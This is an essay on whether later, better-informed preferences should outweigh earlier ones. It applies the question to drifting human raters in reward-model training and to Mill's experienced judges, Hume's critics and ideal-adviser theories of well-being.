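# Do preferences formed after exposure to richer options count for more than earlier ones?

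## What the question is, and why it arises in training AI

Preference change after new experience is a topic in moral philosophy, welfare economics and, more recently, the training of AI systems. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person shows by choosing or by stating a judgment. People often revise their preferences after exposure, which means experiencing an option directly, not just hearing about it. Exposure to richer options means exposure to a set that contains the earlier options and adds others of greater quality, variety or difficulty. Afterwards people may rank even the old options differently, and it is unclear whether the new ranking deserves more trust as a guide to what is valuable. John Stuart Mill thought it did, at least for pleasures, and proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. AI developers face the problem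 because they train systems on human judgments gathered over months, and the preferences of the people giving those judgments change during that time.

In January, a rater (a person who judges AI outputs for a developer) might compare two answers to the question of whether to repay a loan early. Answer X is short and plain: "Yes, because it saves interest." Answer Y is five paragraphs long and includes a question about whether the lender charges a fee for early repayment, a calculation of the savings, and a note on what the AI cannot know. She prefers X. Over the next five months, she reads hundreds of answers better than any she had seen before. In June, she compares the same pair again and prefers Y.

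She may have learned in the meantime that many lenders do charge such a fee. Learning is a change of preference that comes from finding out something true about the options. Here it would give the June verdict better grounds than the January one, at least where the fee matters.

Or her taste may have changed. She knew about the fees all along, but in January she liked an answer she could read in ten seconds, and by June she had come to enjoy thoroughness. She switched without learning anything new about X or Y. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences changed by drift or adaptation are in no sense more informed or more rational than the earlier ones, whereas learning and reasoning can make them so.

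The switch could also be noise, meaning variation that reflects neither learning nor a change of taste. Perhaps she was tired that day in January, picked the shorter answer, and would have chosen Y the next morning. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies AI models trained on data from people whose answers shifted over time.

Finally, exposure may have made her a worse judge. Most of the good answers she read were long and cautious, so she came to treat length and caution as signs of quality, and now rewards them even when the extra paragraphs are padding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of a similar mistake, in which a labeler rewards an answer for sounding confident even though it is wrong. If this happened, her judgment in January was more reliable than her later one.

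Real feedback data contain pairs like this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. If a rater had once picked "Jacob Zuma" and switched after finding out that Zuma had left office, the change would clearly be learning. If the short answer had been "Cyril Ramaphosa", a switch to the longer one would be much harder to interpret, because the added advice is useful to some people and clutter to others.

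The choices alone do not show which reading is right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of people whose evaluations change. It combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", because a change in any of them can alter how a person rates the same event. This simplification is reasonable for the paper's purposes, but someone who wants to know whether the June rater is better informed, or only different, needs facts from outside the model.

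### Indicating value and constituting it

How much the cause of the switch matters depends on how preferences relate to value. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) describes a family of theories on which satisfying a person's preferences constitutes her welfare, so getting what she prefers is itself what makes her better off. If her actual preferences are the ones that count, then X was better for her in January and Y is better for her in June, and the two judgments do not conflict.

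Few philosophers stop there, because people's preferences can be based on false beliefs. Fumagalli defends a version that counts only informed preferences, those a person can form from accurate information and considered judgment. Fumagalli regards as untenable a more demanding version, which counts the preferences someone would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Both versions give a reason to favor the June preference if the rater learned about the fee, but they help little if only the rater's taste changed, since both preferences may then be fully informed.

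On the evidential view, a preference is a fallible sign of what is valuable and does not make it valuable. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, arrived at this view while trying to defend cost-benefit analysis, which measures welfare by what people are willing to pay. They conceded that welfare is not preference satisfaction, since people are sometimes mistaken and sometimes not pursuing their own interests. But they held that economists need only the weaker claim that when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that this does not yet fully solve the problem. Someone still has to show that the conditions hold,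 and in the rater's case that means asking whether she was a good judge of loan advice in January and whether the intervening months made her a better one.

The evidential view is the more natural fit for the feedback that trains AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers mostly ask raters to judge how good a response is of its kind, for example how well it follows the instructions. The rater is estimating how well the response would serve the person who asked, and that estimate can be wrong. The view fits less well when people rate answers to their own questions for their own use. If a user simply likes brevity, it is hard to say what they could be mistaken about.

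The two views also differ on what it means for a later preference to override an earlier one. Overriding can mean discarding the January label, as an engineer discards readings from a broken thermometer. It can also mean outweighing it, as an engineer with one coarse thermometer and one fine one keeps both readings but gives more weight to the fine one. Enough coarse readings can still change the conclusion. On the evidential view, discarding makes sense only if the January label carries no information, say because the rater misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Inexperience doesn't make a label uninformative, so the developer has to calculate how much more weight to give the later report. On the constitutive view, the January preference was never a measurement, so the thermometer comparison doesn't apply. Overriding that preference means declining to give a person what would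 have been good for her at the time.

### Exposure, information, persuasion and time

Between January and June, a rater is exposed to hundreds of answers, but other things can also change her preferences. Five months pass. The developer may give her new information, such as a note stating that early repayment often carries a fee. A colleague or a chatbot may also try to persuade her that careful answers are better.

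If a true piece of information explains the switch, experience was not strictly necessary, because the developer could have told the January rater about the fee and seen whether she changed her mind. Exposure may convey things that are hard to put in a note, such as how tiresome five paragraphs are on a phone or how often a caveat turns out to matter. Persuasion is weaker evidence than information or exposure, because its success depends on the persuader's skill and aims as well as on the truth.

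Exposure and persuasion are harder to separate than they seem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on digital platforms and conclude that preferences there spread less through direct persuasion than through patterned exposure, meaning what people see because of how platforms rank and display content. Whoever selects the options can therefore change preferences without arguing for anything. A person or a model wrote the hundreds of answers the rater read. If it was a model that a developer had already trained to write at length, her new liking for length may come partly from the system she is supposed to be judging.

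Kanwal and Tran also collect evidence that preferences change without exposure to richer options. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often reverse themselves as the smaller one comes within reach. Hunger and arousal alter impatience. The wording of a question matters too, since people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the odds are identical. Choosing can also change a preference. People tend afterwards to value what they picked more and what they rejected less, especially when their initial preference was weak. The rater's choice in January should, if anything, have strengthened her preference for X. But if she spent the spring picking long answers over short ones, those choices may have caused some of the change in her preference that one would like to attribute to the answers themselves.

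Comparison groups can separate some of these effects. Raters who worked on unrelated tasks from January to June show the effect of time alone, and raters who got only the note about fees show the effect of information. A developer's ordinary feedback data include neither group.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. The standard sequence, as Liu and colleagues describe it, starts with a language model that has been trained on a large body of text and then on answers written by people.

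1. The model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt.
2. Raters compare them and mark the one they prefer. Comparing is usually much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.
3. Developers train a reward model on the comparisons. This is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that gives a single number, the score, and training pushes the scores of preferred outputs above those of rejected ones.
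4. Developers train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

Human comparisons remain part of current practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks through which crowd workers help improve its models. In the sequence above, the raters are involved only in the first two steps, and the reward model replaces them in the fourth. What it learned from the January and June comparisons will affect every answer it scores.

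The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(A)$ for the score of output $A$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

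The same model is used for contests between players. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the outcome of a game is random in that setting while each player's ability is fixed, so an upset is luck. When a rater compares X and Y at different times, the two options are fixed but the rater has changed, and the formula has no term for the rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption that a single reward function yields the probabilities of all the comparisons. That function has no subscript for who is judging or when. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) points out that real changes of preference over time therefore show up in the fit as label noise. The model thus misclassifies learning, changes in taste and bias as noise.

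Suppose the rater's January scores are 1 for X and 0 for Y, so she prefers Y with probability 27%, and her June scores are 0 for X and 2 for Y, so she prefers Y with probability 88%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled probability, to which developers fit a single reward, as the average of the individual raters' probabilities. If developers treat the January rater and the June rater as two people, the pooled probability depends on how many labels each supplied.

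| Share of labels from June | Pooled chance of preferring Y | Fitted lead of Y over X |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | −1.00 |
| 20% | 39% | −0.44 |
| 50% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 76% | 1.14 |
| 100% | 88% | 2.00 |

With equal numbers of labels from each month, the fitted scores put Y ahead by 0.30, a view the rater held in neither month. *PEBS* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of raters: when people use a rating scale differently, naive pooling fits an average rater who matches no individual annotator. More troublingly, the winner changes when June's share of the labels passes about 38%. The number of labels the developer happened to buy in each month can therefore determine whether the finished model learns to write like X or like Y, without anyone asking which month's judge was better.

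Pooling also doesn't average the scores themselves. The plain average of the two leads is 0.50, but the fit gives 0.30, because it averages probabilities and the logistic curve flattens out as leads grow. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the general result that when something that affects people's judgments is missing from the data, Bradley-Terry learning combines the differing judgments by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would if the scores were averaged. Suppose two thirds of the labels come from January, when X leads by 1.5, and one third from June, when Y leads by 4. The average lead favours Y, but the pooled chance of preferring Y is only 45%, so X wins.

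More data of the same kind would not fix this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual preference dataset as a list of triples (prompt, preferred response, rejected response), with no field for the rater or the date. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that when each user supplies only one comparison, the average of users' underlying scores cannot be recovered. A developer who recorded names and dates, and had the same rater compare enough pairs in both months, could fit separate scores for January and June. Each set would be accurate for its month, but the developer would still have to decide which set, or what mixture of the two, the model should learn to satisfy.

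## Mill's experienced judges

Mill's rule for comparing two pleasures, given in *Utilitarianism* (1861), is to trust the people who know both. It would settle the choice between January and June if the two answers were pleasures. Mill arrived at the rule while defending the view that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, which critics called a doctrine "worthy only of swine". Earlier utilitarians had replied that pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and carry fewer risks than pleasures of the body, so anyone who wants a lot of pleasure should cultivate them. Mill accepted that reply but thought utilitarians could also hold that some pleasures are better in kind, and he needed a way to find out which ones.

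### The argument of chapter 2

An experienced judge, in Mill's sense, is a person acquainted with both of the options under comparison. The argument goes like this:

1. Ask people who have experienced both pleasures. They must also be equally capable of enjoying both, and Mill adds later that they need the habit of observing their own minds.
2. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one of the two, and no feeling of moral obligation explains the preference, that pleasure is the more desirable.
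3. They may prefer it even though they know that more discontent comes with it, and refuse to trade it for as much of the other as their nature could take in. In that case its quality is so superior that quantity counts for little.
4. People who know and can enjoy both do strongly prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties, meaning the intellect, the feelings and imagination, and the moral sentiments.
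5. The pleasures of those faculties are therefore superior in quality.
6. Where the judges differ, the majority's verdict is final.

The condition about moral obligation excludes choices that people make out of duty. Someone who reads to a sick uncle instead of going dancing has not shown that reading aloud is the greater pleasure.

With the clause about discontent, Mill answers the objection that Socrates often seems less content than a fool. For Mill, being content means having one's desires satisfied, which is easy for a creature with few capacities. A person with greater capacities can be happier even while dissatisfied. Mill writes that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

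Mill defends treating the judges' verdict as final by saying that there is nothing else to appeal to, even on questions of quantity. He argues that we can learn which of two pains is more acute only by asking people who have felt both. That is a good argument about whom to ask, but a weaker one for treating a bare majority as final. Under Mill's rule, a six-to-four split among ten judges would settle the matter just as a unanimous verdict would, although the split leaves far more room for doubt.

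### Preference as evidence of value

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill links preference to value by claiming that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people actually desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. He had already said in chapter 1 that questions of ultimate ends cannot be settled by direct proof, so he had little else to appeal to. Chapter 2 applies the same idea to comparisons. If desire is evidence that a thing is desirable, then a preference for A over B is evidence that A is more desirable. It makes sense to restrict the evidence to people who have experienced both, because someone who has only heard of A desires whatever she imagines A to be.

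Sturgeon (2010), in *Mill's Hedonism*, calls the paragraph where Mill compares "desirable" to "visible" the most frequent target of people who accuse him of a foolish mistake. The usual complaint is that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring. This is a serious problem if Mill meant that desiring a thing makes it desirable, but it does little harm if he meant that desire is fallible evidence, since people can desire what is bad for them just as they can see a mirage.

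Some of Mill's wording in chapter 2 suggests that agreement among the judges is what makes one pleasure better than another. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, argues that this cannot be right, because each judge has to form a preference before there is any agreement to consult. Gibbs compares the judges to people who know every lecture hall in a university and so can report which one seats the most. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, also takes the judges to be reporting something that was true before they spoke. On this reading, Mill's test fits the evidential view, and the judges can be wrong.

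### Plato's philosopher and Hume's critics

Gibbs finds nearly the same argument in book 9 of Plato's *Republic*. Plato gives each of the three parts of the soul its own pleasure, and the lovers of wisdom, honor and gain each call their own life the most pleasant. Plato sides with the philosopher, who alone has tasted all three pleasures and who also has the insight and reasoning to compare them. Like Mill, Plato asks which life is more pleasant, leaving aside which is nobler. Unlike Plato, Mill concedes that the wise may believe the fool is better satisfied than they are.

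David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) relies on judges of art where Mill relies on judges of pleasure. For Hume, a true judge needs good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works and freedom from prejudice, and the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects leather and the other iron, and the company laughs at both until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. The key is evidence anyone can check that the tasters were detecting something real, and Mill has no equivalent evidence for his judges.

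Hume also saw that some changes of preference have nothing to do with better judgment. A man may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume attributes this to temperament and age, and thinks it pointless to argue about which preference is correct. At fifty the man has read all three authors, so he meets Mill's condition of acquaintance, yet his preference for Tacitus may reflect a change in his taste rather than a discovery about Ovid.

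### Whether Socrates knows the fool's pleasures

Alan Ryan, whom Gibbs quotes, doubted that Socrates knows both sides. Ryan wrote in 1974 that a philosopher who indulges himself half-heartedly can no more judge a life of debauchery than a sensualist leafing through Hume can judge the pleasures of philosophy. Gibbs replies that people can judge a way of life they have never lived if they know its ingredients and know about others who live it. He is confident that his own life is more agreeable than that of a poor laborer in Calcutta, because he has experienced milder hunger and humiliation. Socrates ate and drank, kept company with the pleasure-loving Alcibiades, and could compare the time he spent on bodily pleasures with his time on philosophy.

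This reply works better for misery than for pleasure. We can fairly safely infer from one hungry day that a hungry year would be worse, but we may learn little from a few moderate dinners about how a life of feasting feels to someone fully devoted to it.

The reply also weakens Mill's reason for ignoring the fool. If Socrates can learn the fool's side through observation and inference, the fool can presumably learn something of Socrates's side. Gibbs accepts this and mentions a former British prime minister who regretted missing university because he believed it would have opened new realms of experience to him. So the opinion of someone who lacks direct experience counts for less, but it still counts.

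### Judges who go back

Mill knew that many people start out with a passion for noble things and end up idle and selfish. He thought some choose the nearer pleasure while knowing it is worth less, as people do when they ruin their health for an indulgence. Others have lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, and so are no longer qualified judges. Mill calls this capacity "a very tender plant", which dies in most young people whose work and company don't exercise it. They turn to lower pleasures because they can no longer get, or no longer enjoy, anything else.

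Together, the two explanations allow Mill to dismiss any judge who disagrees. Suppose a retired teacher gives up novels for card games and says she prefers the games. If she still admires novels, Mill can say she gave in to temptation, and if she does not, he can say she has lost the capacity to enjoy them. Her preference is excluded in both cases, so the remaining judges nearly all agree because of the rule for choosing them.

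Mill's claim about lost capacity can still be tested, provided that the evidence for the loss is independent of the preference itself. He says that people become incapable of the higher pleasures before they devote themselves to the lower, and that they lose the capacity through lack of time and opportunity. So one could check whether the teacher had leisure to read, whether she can still follow a difficult plot, and whether she enjoys a good novel once she is fifty pages in. If all of this is true and she calmly prefers cards, she is the counterexample Mill doubted had ever existed. Mill offers no observations of this kind and only states what he believes they would show.

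A lifelong scholar may likewise have lost the ability to enjoy a lower pleasure, such as a village dance. Mill requires judges who are equally susceptible to both pleasures, so he should exclude the scholar's vote along with the teacher's. But he looks for lost capacities only among people who prefer the lower pleasure.

### A self-selected panel

Even judges with both capacities intact may be an unusual group. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill on The Good Life* (2020) explains that Mill thinks virtually everyone knows the bodily pleasures, while only some people are cultivated enough to enjoy the distinctively human ones to any extent. Many of those people presumably kept up the cultivation because it suited them. Suppose 100 people take up opera, 30 come to love it and 70 drift away. A survey of only those who fully appreciate opera would find 100% in favor, while a survey of everyone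 who tried it would find 30%. It is hard to say which figure to trust, because the 70 may have quit just before they would have started to enjoy it, or they may have judged correctly that opera had little to offer them.

Gibbs considers whether Mill's appeal to experience says only that people who stick with a way of life would not swap it for another, which is trivial. He gives the same answer he gives Ryan, that people can assess a way of life without having lived it. That may qualify opera lovers to judge a life without opera, but it doesn't make them typical of the people who tried opera. Gibbs's narrow reading of Mill's thesis is more useful here, because it allows for decent, intelligent people who want the higher pleasures only from time to time. The life that is best in itself need not be best for every person, and someone of modest talents who uses them fully may be living the most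 pleasant life open to her. Gibbs finds support in *On Liberty*, where Mill writes that people differ so much in their sources of pleasure that they need different modes of life. This reading makes Mill more consistent, but it limits what the judges' verdict can show. If the verdict holds only for people with the judges' gifts, it cannot by itself show that the 70 were wrong to leave.

### Dignity and pleasure

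Mill also speculates about why the judges refuse to trade down. He mentions pride and the love of liberty, power and excitement, but settles on "a sense of dignity". Elizabeth Anderson, in *Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), took this to mean that the judges prefer the pleasures of certain faculties because they judge them "to be more dignified", not because they find them more pleasant (quoted in Schaupp 2013, *Books before Chocolate*). She concluded that Mill was appealing to the value of something other than pleasure, which his official hedonism forbids (reported in Beaumont 2021, *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*). Long (1992), in *Mill's Higher Pleasures and the Choice of Character*, describes the dilemma that many readers see here. If higher pleasures are better because they contain more pleasure, the talk of quality is superfluous, and if they are better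 for some other reason, Mill's hedonism is hard to defend.

Saunders thinks Mill can reply that nobility might make a pleasure more valuable without being a separate ingredient of a good life. Only pleasures would then make a life better, but noble ones would do so to a greater degree. Saunders considers it little more than a semantic question whether to call this view hedonism.

Anyone who uses the judges as evidence still has to know what they are reporting. If they rank pleasures by dignity, their verdict is evidence about dignity and may reveal little about enjoyment. Mill's condition about moral obligation excludes duty from the comparison but not pride. A person who would be embarrassed to prefer darts to Schubert may sincerely report preferring Schubert. It would help to ask her separately how much she enjoyed each activity and which enjoyment she thinks more highly of.

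Anderson still thought experience could test value. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, explains that she treats Mill's own life as the model case of an experiment that can disconfirm a conception of the good. Mill's father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory, which measures pleasures by amount alone. At twenty he fell into a depression, and he later found relief in Wordsworth's poetry. His case is better evidence than a simple change of taste because he had expected to be happy living by Bentham's theory and was not.

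### Schaupp's charge and Saunders's reply

Schaupp objects that Mill treats the superiority of the higher pleasures as an empirical matter but gives inconclusive evidence for it. Mill's examples are people who would refuse to become animals, fools or ignoramuses. But a person who became a pig would lose friendship, conversation and books. If she stays human, she keeps all of these and can still eat and sleep, so her refusal may show only that she likes variety.

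If refusing to give up a pleasure altogether proved that it was superior, bodily and mental pleasures would each be superior to the other. Schaupp notes, following Anderson, that most people would probably not give up a life of books and chocolate for a perfectly pleasant life of just books. Gibbs imagines an offer to spend twelve months as a disembodied spirit, free to think about anything, but without sensations, emotions or the physical presence of friends. He thinks even Socrates would decline.

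Saunders answers that Mill was not trying to prove that people prefer the higher pleasures. His opponents, perhaps including Thomas Carlyle, who had mocked "pig philosophy", already believed that poetry was worth more than a childish game. Mill started from that shared belief and showed that a utilitarian could hold it too. Saunders compares this to Judith Jarvis Thomson's defense of abortion, which grants for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person and so should not be faulted for failing to prove it. As for variety, Saunders says that a fair test compares some amount of one pleasure with some amount of the other, never with a package of both. He admits that Mill was careless here and probably should not have moved from comparing pleasures to comparing modes of existence.

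This is a convincing defense of Mill's consistency, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Mill called the judges' preference an "unquestionable fact", but he and his opponents only assumed it.

A fair test would also be harder to run than Mill implies. Gibbs points out that preferences between pleasures depend heavily on circumstances. A hungry person would rather eat dinner than study metaphysics, and even a favorite symphony becomes tiresome the tenth time it is heard in a day. When circumstances are equal, a keen athlete who also loves the theater may have no preference between a run and a play. Gibbs also imagines a man who can dine with brilliant talkers who serve mediocre food or with superb cooks who are dull company. He enjoys evenings with the talkers more, but he would not give up dining with the cooks for any number of them.

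### How much lower pleasure a higher one outweighs

Scholars have long disputed Mill's remark about refusing any quantity of the other pleasure. Riley (2009), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part II*, holds that the superiority is infinite, so that even a bit of the higher pleasure is worth more than any finite amount of the lower, and a reasonable hedonist never sacrifices the higher for the lower. Christoph Schmidt-Petri had argued in 2003 that Mill's sentence is only a conditional. As Saunders summarizes the point, if people prefer a pleasure regardless of quantity, they must prefer it for its quality, but it does not follow that they prefer every higher pleasure regardless of quantity. Schmidt-Petri, in *On an Interpretation of Mill's Qualitative Utilitarianism* (2006), added that Riley's supporting quotations lose their force when read in context. Riley, in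 *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities* (2008), answered that Schmidt-Petri had missed Mill's central idea that there are different kinds of pleasant feeling, some intrinsically more valuable than others.

Saunders (2011), in *Reinterpreting the Form of Qualitative Hedonism Advanced by J.S. Mill*, disagrees with both. In his later paper he defines quality as value per unit of quantity, so that if $q$ is the quality of a pleasure and $n$ its amount,

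$$\text{value} = q \times n$$

If an hour of reading has a quality of 3 and an hour of eating chocolate a quality of 1, then one hour of reading is worth more than two hours of chocolate but less than four. On Riley's account, no number of hours of chocolate would outweigh the hour of reading.

Saunders illustrates trade-offs between quality and quantity with the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who wrote one famous paper in 1963 and little else of note. A hiring committee might reasonably prefer someone with many slightly weaker papers, but it would still prefer Gettier to someone with any number of papers at the level of an average undergraduate. So a large enough gap in quality can make quantity almost irrelevant, even though smaller gaps do not.

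Beaumont notes that Mill limits the quantity to what the judges' "nature is capable of". A human life has room for only so much pleasure. If the limit is 100,000 units of the lower pleasure, a single unit of a higher one need only be worth 100,001 of them to satisfy Mill's wording. The lower pleasures of two full lives would then outweigh it, which could never happen on Riley's account. Beaumont also suggests that Mill is ranking whole modes of existence, such as a life with the capacity to read against a life without it. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics similarly distinguishes refusing to trade any bit of higher pleasure from refusing to trade the capacity for it. A person can put down a book to eat dessert and still refuse to become unable to read. Kraut (2024) defends another moderate position, that enough distinctively human goods outrank any amount of the goods available to an oyster.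 He thinks this position fits Plato and Aristotle.

No record of choices could establish that one pleasure is infinitely superior to another, because judges only ever turn down finite offers. Someone who refuses 1,000 hours of chocolate might accept 10,000. Riley's reading also makes Mill rely more on his excuses for judges who choose the lower pleasure. If trade-offs can be reasonable, a judge who leaves her book for dessert may still consider reading the superior pleasure. On Riley's reading they never are, so her choice shows either weakness or disagreement, and Mill has to explain why it doesn't count against his view.

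### What the test needs

The judges' preference is evidence only if they have experienced both options. Their experience of each should be direct, under comparable conditions, and recent enough to remember. Former patients, who have known both illness and health, come closer to meeting these conditions than a philosopher who judges the pleasure of feasting only by watching others. The panel should also include people who tried the richer option and gave it up.

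The judges also need some independence from one another. Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes* (2008), explains why, using a theory of mind that Mill took from his father, James Mill. On this theory, pleasure spreads from one idea to others that a person associates with it. A miser associates five dollars with a coffee, a used paperback and everything else it could buy, until thinking of the money is more pleasant than thinking of any single purchase. Mill considered this a mistake, since the money can buy only one of those things. The judges expose it because nearly everyone has both saved and spent money, and very few people are misers. But in a town where every parent raised their children to be misers, the majority would confirm the mistake.

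In notes on Plato's *Gorgias* that Gibbs quotes, Mill wrote that people catch the love of virtue "by inspiration or sympathy" from those they admire, rather than acquiring it by reasoning. If a hundred students catch their love of poetry from one teacher in the same way, their agreement is not a hundred independent pieces of evidence for poetry's value. Gibbs reads Mill as also wanting judges to correct their impressions against the considered opinion of others, which is sensible as long as each judge has first given a verdict alone.

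Finally, someone has to check that experience has not damaged the judges' ability to assess the earlier option. Ideal-adviser theories, which define a person's good as what a better-informed version of her would want for her, need the same check. Gibbs imagines wine connoisseurs who agree that one glass of Château d'Yquem is more pleasant than a whole bottle of ordinary Sauternes, and says Mill would conclude that the Yquem is superior in kind. But after years of drinking Yquem, they may have learned what the ordinary wine lacks, or they may have lost the ability to enjoy it. One could test this by serving them several ordinary wines without labels. If they can still tell the good ones from the bad as well as people who drink nothing else, and still enjoy the good ones, their preference is informative about both wines. If every ordinary wine now tastes thin to them, someone else should judge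 the Sauternes, though they may still be right about the Yquem.

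## Whether a changed person can judge for the earlier one

A connoisseur who can no longer enjoy ordinary Sauternes knows more about wine than she did as a student, but she may be a poor judge of what her student self should have drunk. Philosophers who define a person's good by what she would desire if she knew more face the same difficulty. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says Mill's experienced judges helped inspire this approach. It works only if the informed person remains similar enough to the original one to speak for her, and it isn't obvious that anyone could learn so much and still be that similar.

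### What an informed self would want

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at times when they can affect what she wants. A smoker might picture a diseased lung just as she reaches for the packet. If she still wants the cigarette after many sessions, the desire counts as rational. Brandt wanted the process to be free of value judgments, so a desire fails the test only if facts and logic extinguish it.

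An informed person's own wants can be a bad guide to an uninformed person's needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the showtimes, but a fully informed version of her would already know them and would not want to look. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on how an AI might work out what people value, uses this example to explain why several philosophers stopped asking what the informed self wants and asked instead what she would advise her uninformed self.

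In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a man, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with faultless reasoning. He calls the resulting person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if he were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and although he also knows how distasteful Lonnie will find clear fluids, he would still want Lonnie to want them.

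Developers usually ask raters which answer they prefer, and the June rater picks Y for the loan question. Railton's question is which answer she would want her January self to want. She might then pick X, because she remembers giving up on anything longer than a paragraph in January.

Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, rather than Lonnie-Plus's wishes, make the fluids good for Lonnie. The same facts explain why a well-informed adviser would recommend them. He compares the adviser to someone who knows all the physics of a uranium sample and therefore gives a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth. That person's judgment doesn't make the chance one fifth. In this respect Railton's theory resembles the evidential view, except that his adviser never makes a mistake. He admits in a footnote that giving someone the information may change the interests one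 is trying to measure. In another footnote he ties a person's good to the facts that hold at a given time, and sets aside how interests change over the years.

### Comparing lives from the inside

Lonnie's adviser needs to know only some physiology, but an adviser choosing between whole lives needs to know what each would be like. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single judge could make good use of all that knowledge. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, his argument starts from the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by a person who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

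Suppose an adviser has to compare life as a sailor with life as a nun who enters a convent at eighteen. She might live one and then the other. But if she sails first and remembers it, she experiences the convent as a retired sailor would, comparing her cell with a ship's cabin, which the real nun would never do. *Against utilitarianism*, a step-by-step outline of Sobel's argument, calls this adviser the "serial" agent.

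The alternative is to give the adviser amnesia. She forgets each life before starting the next, so she lives the nun's life as the nun would, and she recovers all her memories at the end. She then has to compare the lives from some particular outlook. Remembering forty years of prayer alongside forty years at sea may be very unlike having lived the nun's life. The adviser's opinion of the convent may therefore differ from the nun's, and it is hard to see why the adviser's should be the correct one. Sobel adds that the whole process might drive her insane.

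Two more of his objections apply to more ordinary judges. The first is that a person's outlook changes with age, so her informed selves at twenty, forty and sixty may give conflicting advice, and picking one looks arbitrary. The second is that an adviser used to perfect faculties might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as a healthy person might judge her own life after a severe brain injury. She would be reacting to the drop from her own condition, which is a poor measure of how good the ordinary life is. The wine connoisseur could make the same mistake about Sauternes.

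*Against utilitarianism* traces much of the argument's force to the assumption that the adviser must never err. Without that assumption, she can do her best, as people do when they rank ice creams. Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis would have her compare lives two at a time and award points, which deals with ties and cycles and gives an accurate but inexact ranking. The essay on AI suggests simulating versions of the person who have developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a parliament. No member needs to have lived every life, but none can compare her own life with all the others. The essay concedes that this flaw might rule the parliament out as a definition of a person's good, but proposes it only as a way for an AI to find out roughly what is good for someone.

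Sobel's argument is much more damaging to the view that an informed self's preference constitutes a person's good than to the view that it is evidence of that good, since evidence can be useful without being right in every case, as a definition must be. His claim about bias is a problem for both views, though. If every version of a person who has lived in luxury looks down on plain living, consulting more of them won't correct the bias.

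### Whether the adviser is still the same person

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asked why a person should listen to her informed self. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates the problem with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her informed self needs empathy that the woman herself lacks. The informed self may then wish her to be gentler, but the woman may not care and could reply that this adviser is somebody else. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about.

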